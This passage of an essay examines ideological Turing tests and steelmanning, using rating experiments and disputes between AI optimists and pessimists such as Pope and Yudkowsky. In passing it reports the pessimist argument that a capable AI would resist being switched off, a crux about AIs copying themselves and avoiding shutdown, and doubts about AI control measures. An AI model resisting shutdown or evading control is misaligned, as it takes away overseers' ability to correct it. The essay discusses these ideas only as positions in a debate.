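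A separate group of 1,200 raters, 200 from each side, then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten people from each side rated each reason, without knowing which side its writer was on.

Brand and colleagues set two criteria for passing. An imitation met the absolute criterion if people who held the view rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). It met the relative criterion if it matched the average rating those people gave to genuine reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. All the ratings in this table come from people who hold the view in the first column.

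| View | Mean rating of genuine reasons | Mean rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations passing, absolute | Imitations passing, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
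| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

The veganism figures show why the test needs a baseline. Non-vegans rated each other's reasons at 4.49 on average, close to "neither agree nor disagree", while vegans rated each other's at 6.00. To pass by the absolute criterion, vegans therefore had to write reasons that non-vegans rated much higher than those of other non-vegans. Only 32% of vegans' imitations passed, compared with 71% of non-vegans' imitations, which makes non-vegans appear to understand the other side far better. The relative criterion set the pass mark at 4 for vegans' imitations and 6 for non-vegans' imitations, and both groups passed 71% of the time.

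The baseline makes the comparison fair, but the ratings still measure agreement, not whether raters recognized a reason as one their own side would give. Non-vegans rated the reasons *for* veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than the reasons against it. A vegan who mistakenly gave their own reasons for veganism would therefore probably have scored about as well with non-vegan raters as one who imitated a non-vegan perfectly. Caplan's voters were supposed to look for an impostor, whereas these raters said only whether they agreed, and people can agree with a reason that has nothing to do with why they hold their view.

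Brand and colleagues leave open whether pass rates of 54% to 71% are surprisingly good or surprisingly bad. The average ratings help a little in judging this. Genuine reasons were rated higher than imitations on all six views, but the gap was tiny on veganism, about a quarter of a point on Brexit, and between half and three quarters of a point on vaccines. People seem to know roughly what their opponents say, though better on some subjects than on others.

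Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers had also put them into the first person and removed the many insults. One writer had explained opposition to vaccines by saying "They are one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic or have trackers inside them. The raters saw a first-person statement about becoming magnetic or having trackers, without the insult. This editing was sensible for measuring whether writers knew the other side's reasons. But an impostor in Caplan's chat room who called the side he claimed to be on idiots would soon have been found out, so the pass rates probably overstate how well the writers could pose as the other side.

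Brand and colleagues predicted that people who spent more time researching a topic, or discussing it with those who disagreed, would be more likely to pass. They found no support for either prediction. On veganism, by the absolute criterion, those people were less likely to pass. That may be because vegans talk about veganism more and also faced the harder task. The measure was also crude, since people estimated their own habits and nobody checked what they had read or whom they had talked to. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that years of arguing with the other side will teach people what it thinks.

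Writers who passed also thought somewhat better of their opponents. Petrova (2026) reported this under the headline *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, but the effect on Brexit was small. Among writers who failed, 38% disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 41% among those who passed. On veganism, the share who disagreed that their opponents were immoral was 44% among those who failed and 70% among those who passed by the absolute criterion, but 56% and 58% by the relative one. Most of the large gap on veganism therefore depends on the absolute criterion, the same unfair standard that made vegans look bad at the test. Even the small link could be causal in either direction, since people who respect their opponents may try harder to represent them.

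### Arguing the other side as an exercise

Taking the test might do people some good even if passing it proves little. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, examined this with 203 participants, mostly students at an American university. They told about half to defend the opposite of their real opinion on an issue such as abortion. 151 participants prepared for 25 minutes and then debated a partner for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat, while the other 52 wrote a statement without debating anyone. Other participants from the same session tried to spot the pretenders and chose the better argument. Participants could earn money or course credit for convincing these judges that they were sincere and that their argument was better.

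Writing from the other side made people feel 0.45 standard deviations warmer towards those who disagreed with them, but the effect was no longer detectable at a follow-up, typically about four weeks later. Debating from the other side had a smaller immediate effect of 0.26 standard deviations, and the effect was still present at the follow-up, when it measured 0.37.

The difference between the formats is suggestive at best. Only 25 people wrote from the other side, and the writing sessions took place a year after the debates. Within the debates, people who argued the other side did not warm to their opponents detectably more than people who argued their own. The lasting benefit may have come more from having a civil conversation than from pretending. The researchers also matched each pretender with someone who held the pretender's real opinion, so the pretenders never debated anyone who believed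 the view they were pretending to hold.

Participants who convinced the judges didn't warm to their opponents more than other participants did, which makes it hard to argue that the exercise works by teaching people to pass the test. Participants could also use language models to prepare, so a convincing performance might partly reflect the model's knowledge of the other side.

People who wrote from the opposite side also moved towards it in their own opinions, by 0.91 standard deviations, and much of the shift remained at the follow-up. This is a problem for Caplan's broader suggestion that a position is more likely to be true if people who learn to explain it almost always come to agree with it. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so the participants' shift towards a side is no evidence that it was right.

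### Reasons or slogans?

Mastroianni and his colleagues suspect that their impostors did well because Americans hear about Democrats and Republicans all the time. People in Britain likewise hear about Brexit and vaccines all the time. Someone can learn from a headline that opponents of a vaccine think its makers rushed it, then write a sentence those opponents will agree with. This familiarity could explain most of the passes in these experiments.

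Technical disputes are different because a claim can be familiar even when few people have heard the argument for it. Suppose an AI optimist, writing as a pessimist, says that a very capable AI would resist being switched off. Pessimists would agree, but one might ask why a machine built to prove theorems would care about being switched off. An optimist who knows only the claim might answer that it would fear death, as a person does. Pessimists usually answer that a machine can't prove theorems while it is off, and that staying on helps with almost any goal. A follow-up question would reveal the optimist's misunderstanding, but a rater who only scores statements on a seven-point scale can't ask one.

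Caplan's hour of questions is therefore an important part of his design, but the experiments with Democrats, Republicans, vegans and Brexit voters left it out. Mastroianni and his colleagues note that judges may not know what to ask, and that everybody may start to look suspicious under questioning. The podcaster Liron Shapira has attempted the test on AI risk, where judges are harder to choose than they were for veganism. A pessimist who worries about the goals that training instils might reject an accurate statement by one who worries about competing companies. A reader of Econlib raised the same difficulty about libertarians, who disagree among themselves about a good deal.

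Real believers can also know only the slogans, so an impostor who matches them has understood the view only about as well as its average holder. Caplan partly avoided this problem by putting his impostors among people with doctorates and insisting on comparisons within the same field. An equivalent test for a dispute about AI alignment would place the optimist among pessimists who have worked on the problem and let other such pessimists ask the questions.

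## How have these norms fared in arguments between AI optimists and pessimists?

Hardly anyone who argues about AI has to take Caplan's Ideological Turing Test. Most of the arguing happens on podcasts and in comment threads, where nobody has agreed on any rules. When steelmanning came up on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky turned it down because he wanted people to understand what he was saying, rather than come up with a charitable version of it.

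In a LessWrong discussion of Fridman's courteous interview with Yudkowsky, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one viewer was glad that Fridman gave Yudkowsky time to speak but felt that Fridman often missed the point. In the viewer's account, Fridman would change the subject just as Yudkowsky was getting to an important idea, and Yudkowsky had to start building towards another one. Steelmanning wouldn't have helped, because Fridman had to understand the argument before he could strengthen it.

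### Pope's objections

Earlier that year Yudkowsky had appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He told the hosts that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and they dropped the rest of their agenda. In the episode's introduction, included in the *Full Transcript*, co-host Ryan Sean Adams says he wanted to refute some of this but didn't know enough to disagree.

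Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, knew enough to respond. He had seen people complain that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments, so he went through the interview in order, quoting passages and explaining why he disagreed.

Yudkowsky commented that Pope's post was "kinda long" and asked which part Pope considered strongest, so that he could test that one. He was also surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed talk for a lay audience, and suggested that Pope pick an item from "A List of Lethalities", his written list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope replied that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post answering item 16, where Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that training an AI hard on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal in new situations. In those seven months, that post had drawn less than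 a twentieth as many comments as the podcast post drew in a day.

Pope chose his answer to Yudkowsky's claim that current AI doesn't improve itself as his strongest point. He was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky was simply wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it, whereas a person keeps learning throughout life. Pope admitted he had never imagined that anyone would compare a lifetime of learning with a single run of a finished model. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his post and explained why he thought the corrected argument was also wrong.

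So the point Pope was most confident about rested partly on a misreading. He would probably have caught it if he had asked Yudkowsky first, as Pruś and Sikora's procedure requires critics to do. Pope could have steelmanned the argument he thought he had heard without noticing that Yudkowsky had made a different one.

### How wide is the space of minds?

Another of Pope's objections shows how much a critic's task depends on which norm the critic follows. Yudkowsky had told the Bankless podcast that the space of possible minds is very wide. He asked listeners to picture a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, and compared humans to cars of the same make and model painted slightly different colours. If an AI could be anywhere in the sphere, nobody should expect it to want what people want.

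Pope called this picture "extremely misleading", partly because of the geometry. If you describe each mind by millions of numbers, Pope expects the minds that anyone can actually build to lie along thin strands in the space those numbers define, rather than being spread evenly through it. The strands are like a thread tangled up in a room. You need three numbers to locate a point in the room but only one to locate a point on the thread, and the thread fills almost none of the room. Pope cites a method of training networks with about 30 million adjustable numbers, in which 40 or fewer dimensions are enough to describe all the possible results. He concedes that ordinary training is much less restricted.

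He also thinks near-future AI systems will be fairly similar to people. They learn mostly by prediction and a little from reward, and he thinks the brain does the same. They also learn mainly from text that people wrote.

Pope makes a good case against the spoken version, arguing that the sphere misleads listeners about the AI that companies are likely to build. But both could be right, because Yudkowsky was talking about possible minds and Pope about likely ones. The space of possible minds can be wide even if the likely ones occupy a small part of it, so, as Pope's answer shows, its width proves little by itself.

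To answer a steelman, Pope would have to construct a version of the argument that holds even if his own geometry is right. Two AI systems from the same thin strand might still have different goals, and a small difference could matter a great deal once a system is powerful. The question would then be how much goals vary along the strand. One reader of the exchange wanted something like this, saying that the two pictures didn't obviously conflict and that Pope should have checked whether a related argument still worked on his own assumptions. Pope's claim that networks trained in similar ways represent the world in similar ways is the start of a reply, but an AI could represent human wishes accurately without sharing them.

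To pass an ideological Turing test, Pope would have to argue as a pessimist, without his objections and improvements. He would have to explain the purpose of the sphere, which is probably to warn against assuming that anything intelligent will have human motives, rather than to estimate volume. A judge might then ask why a system that learns from human writing wouldn't turn out human. Someone who knew only the picture might repeat that the sphere is very big, while a pessimist would more likely say that predicting what people write requires knowing what they want, which is different from wanting it too. Pope may well have been able to give that answer, but he didn't need to in a list of objections.

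### The podcast or the written case?

Readers argued at length about Yudkowsky's reply. One called it enraging because alignment researchers often complain that critics ignore their arguments, and this critic had studied them. Another said that nobody should tell people to read many long articles before disagreeing, then dismiss someone who has read them.

Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had already debated at length with researchers such as Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and said that declining to answer every long criticism isn't the same as refusing criticism. That seems fair, since asking a critic for his best point is a reasonable way to ration time, and Yudkowsky did answer the point that Pope chose.

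Yudkowsky's complaint about the podcast is weaker. One reader suggested that Pope was addressing the podcast's listeners, who had heard the simple version of the argument. Another noted that nobody in the interview mentioned "A List of Lethalities", so most listeners would never find it. By answering what they had heard, Pope did them the same sort of service that Yudkowsky had done by going on the show.

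The version of an argument that a critic should answer depends on the conclusion the critic wants to draw. A critic who says that the interview misled its listeners has to answer the interview, but one who says that AI pessimism is mistaken has to answer the best written case for it, because a careless remark on a podcast is poor evidence against a careful essay. Pope's long post answers the interview well and the best written case only in part, though he had also answered item 16 separately.

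A debater can catch some misreadings in advance by rehearsing the opponent's position. Liron Shapira did this before debating Robin Hanson, an economist who is much less worried than Shapira about AI causing human extinction. Rehearsing makes a debater look for an opponent's reasons as well as his conclusions, even if no one from the other side judges the result.

### Eight weeks of trying

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time to understand each other. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really absorbed the arguments.

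Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested that suspicion in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They paid participants by the hour. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

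Participants forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also answered some broader questions. All figures in this table are medians.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
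| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the public and political response to AI that spring. The arguments seem to have changed people's minds very little. Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report somewhat more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

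The two sides seemed to understand each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both views, and the two sides' lists matched well. Both sides said that sceptics doubt theoretical arguments without real examples and think it very hard to kill everyone. One sceptic, writing as a concerned participant, described his own side's "smug dismissiveness".

The survey was an easier test than Caplan's, though. The researchers judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, but some said unprompted that it hadn't. Many answers were also only a sentence long, which is too short to show whether the writer knew the other side's reasons or just its slogans.

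Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to cite the need for caution about terrible but unlikely outcomes as a good reason for worry. That argument is natural for someone who thinks the outcome unlikely, but unnecessary for someone who puts the risk at 25%. The sceptics seem to have included the case for concern that they themselves found most persuasive, which is another example of Stevens's egocentric charity.

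The search produced about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a typical pair of opponents would be after each possible answer, then averaged the two results, weighted by how likely each answer was. They found that learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or roughly 5%.

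This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% estimate averages out to 0.1% even if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero, so a greater chance would mean the original forecast was too low. Sceptics can therefore expect to change their minds only slightly on average, even if a rare discovery would alarm them.

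The two sides also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. A sceptic can summarise the mammal argument accurately and still doubt that it has much bearing on software.

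*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists said on Fridman's podcast and similarly found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morals. This took far less effort than eight weeks of calls because nobody had to bring the speakers together. But the speakers had no chance to correct the analysis, so it is weaker evidence about what they meant.

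### A statement both sides signed

Two essays published in April 2025 became standard statements of opposite views. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, debated several times with Kapoor and Narayanan's team, which wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argued against six theses taken from its opponents' essay rather than from off-the-cuff remarks, and thanked them for the effort they had put into the debates. Kapoor and Narayanan's team wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up confusions. The guide warned that people committed to one worldview find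 it hard to understand another, and that a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find.

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a workshop and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term, but to their surprise they found none. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither team, then drafted a statement from conversations with both. The others rewrote it until they agreed that it represented their views, and the magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

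The statement has eleven points of agreement. Both teams think that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that alignment is unsolved. Both want outside auditors to check advanced systems, and neither would let current AI control critical systems. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, arrived within ten years, though Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect that to happen.

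The remaining disagreements are large. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection needed if alignment falls short. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

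This is better evidence of understanding than the forecasters' survey, because each side approved the description of its own view. But it only covers what each side thinks, since neither team had to explain the other's reasons. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote mostly about the next few years, where their predictions overlap, whereas the forecasters had to argue about 2100. The two teams' agreement on policy is useful even if they never agree about what 2035 will look like.

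### Who will develop the sceptics' case?

All these exchanges depended on sceptics who knew the subject well, and there may be a systematic shortage of them. Someone who finds the first arguments for AI risk convincing is likely to keep reading and may end up working on the problem, but someone who finds them silly moves on to other things. After twenty years the pessimists' case has had hundreds of careful revisions, while the sceptics' case consists largely of first reactions. A newcomer who compares the two will find the pessimists' case more impressive, even if the sceptics were right to dismiss it.

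Hanson has described a related pattern, which Pope mentions in his post. Small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own vocabulary. Outsiders don't bother to learn it, so they object to the beliefs in general terms without addressing the specific arguments.

One reader who replied to Bensinger's post argued that when reasonable people dismiss AI risk with arguments that seem naive, those who know the literature should steelman those arguments by trying to extract whatever is valuable in them. But this leaves pessimists to build the case against their own view, which is open to Brennan's objection that people judge an argument's strength by what they already believe.

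The same reader suggested instead paying reasonable sceptics to study the arguments in much more depth. Sceptics who develop their own case can say when somebody misstates it, and they may find objections that no pessimist would think of. The forecasting project was a small trial of this, since it paid sceptics to read and argue for eight weeks. They understood the other side better than most critics do and still weren't persuaded, which counts against the idea that sceptics disagree only because they haven't read the arguments. But most of them were generalists whose main job was to forecast, so they had little opportunity to produce a technical case like Pope's. Funders also decide which sceptics are reasonable, and in this field they are often people who are worried about AI.

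Some people want such a case. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a viewer complained that the scientist Stephen Wolfram had offered Yudkowsky no substantive opposition, and asked whether there were any debates with better-prepared optimists. Another reader searched with a chatbot's help, and the best result was a panel discussion with the AI researcher Joscha Bach.

### Do pessimists break their own rules?

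In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. At one point they say the argument so far should be enough, then address readers who remain unconvinced. A LessWrong commenter took this to mean that nobody could reasonably disagree with a key premise, and that anyone who did was reasoning from bias. The commenter said that a community that recommends steelmanning, charity and assuming good faith ought to hold its own book to that standard.

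Another member replied that these norms differ from one another and that none of them forbids pointing out a possible bias. The book did not accuse any particular reader, and the passage could mean only that the main argument was over and answers to common objections came next. The member then asked which strong argument the book had failed to address. The critic said that was a subject for another thread, and the member answered that the complaint had no point without such an argument.

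The defender was right to separate the norms, since an author can explain why some people resist a conclusion and still answer their best arguments. The critic also had a reasonable point about decency, because readers who disagree for good reasons won't enjoy being told that they may be biased. But that complaint is about how the book treats its readers, and to show that Yudkowsky and Soares had dodged the strongest opposing case, the critic needed to say what that case was.

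A 2026 YouTube debate moderated by Shapira raised the question of who should judge such disputes. Yudkowsky's opponent, an anonymous director of an AI lab, kept telling viewers to "ask your clanker", meaning their chatbot. One viewer transcribed the debate and asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to fact-check it. A chatbot can help settle a disagreement about a published result, but when debaters disagree about what one of them meant, viewers would do better to ask that person.
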